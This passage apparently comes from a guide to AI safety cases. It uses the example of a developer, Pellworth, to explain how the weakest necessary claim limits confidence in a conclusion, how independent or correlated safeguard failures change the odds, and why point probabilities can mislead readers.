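Pellworth could truthfully announce that outsiders had verified "three of four" claims, but a reader's confidence in the conclusion still couldn't exceed 70%, because the unchecked claim is the weakest. Even perfect evidence for the other three wouldn't raise that limit. Many readers would wrongly take the announcement to mean that the conclusion was at least 75% certain, or that only a detail was missing. If an evaluator checked the account records and raised the probability of the fourth claim from 0.70 to 0.95, the probability of the conclusion would rise from 0.57 to 0.77, assuming the claims are independent, and its lower and upper limits would become 0.75 and 0.90.

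The calculation also assumes that the four claims, if true, are enough to justify the conclusion. If the reader is only 90% sure of that, the figure falls from 0.57 to about 0.51.

A different rule applies when any one of several safeguards is enough. Developers often layer safeguards so that one can stop what another misses. Suppose a reader is 70% sure that a filter would stop an attacker and 80% sure that account monitoring would. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06, so the chance that at least one works is 0.94. If the filter fails whenever the monitoring does, for instance because the same trick defeats both, the chance that at least one works is only 0.80. A safety case should therefore state whether its conclusion needs all the supporting claims or just one, and give any evidence that the safeguards fail independently.

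These probabilities look more precise than they are. Nobody can measure the 0.70 probability given to Pellworth's statement about unfiltered access, and two careful readers could reasonably choose 0.50 and 0.90 instead. If the claims are independent, their results would be 0.41 and 0.73. Customers might treat a single figure in Pellworth's system card as a test result, so the public register should leave the probabilities out. Readers who use their own can try several values to see whether the decision changes. They can also skip the numbers and look for the necessary claim with the weakest support, since the conclusion can't be more certain than that claim.
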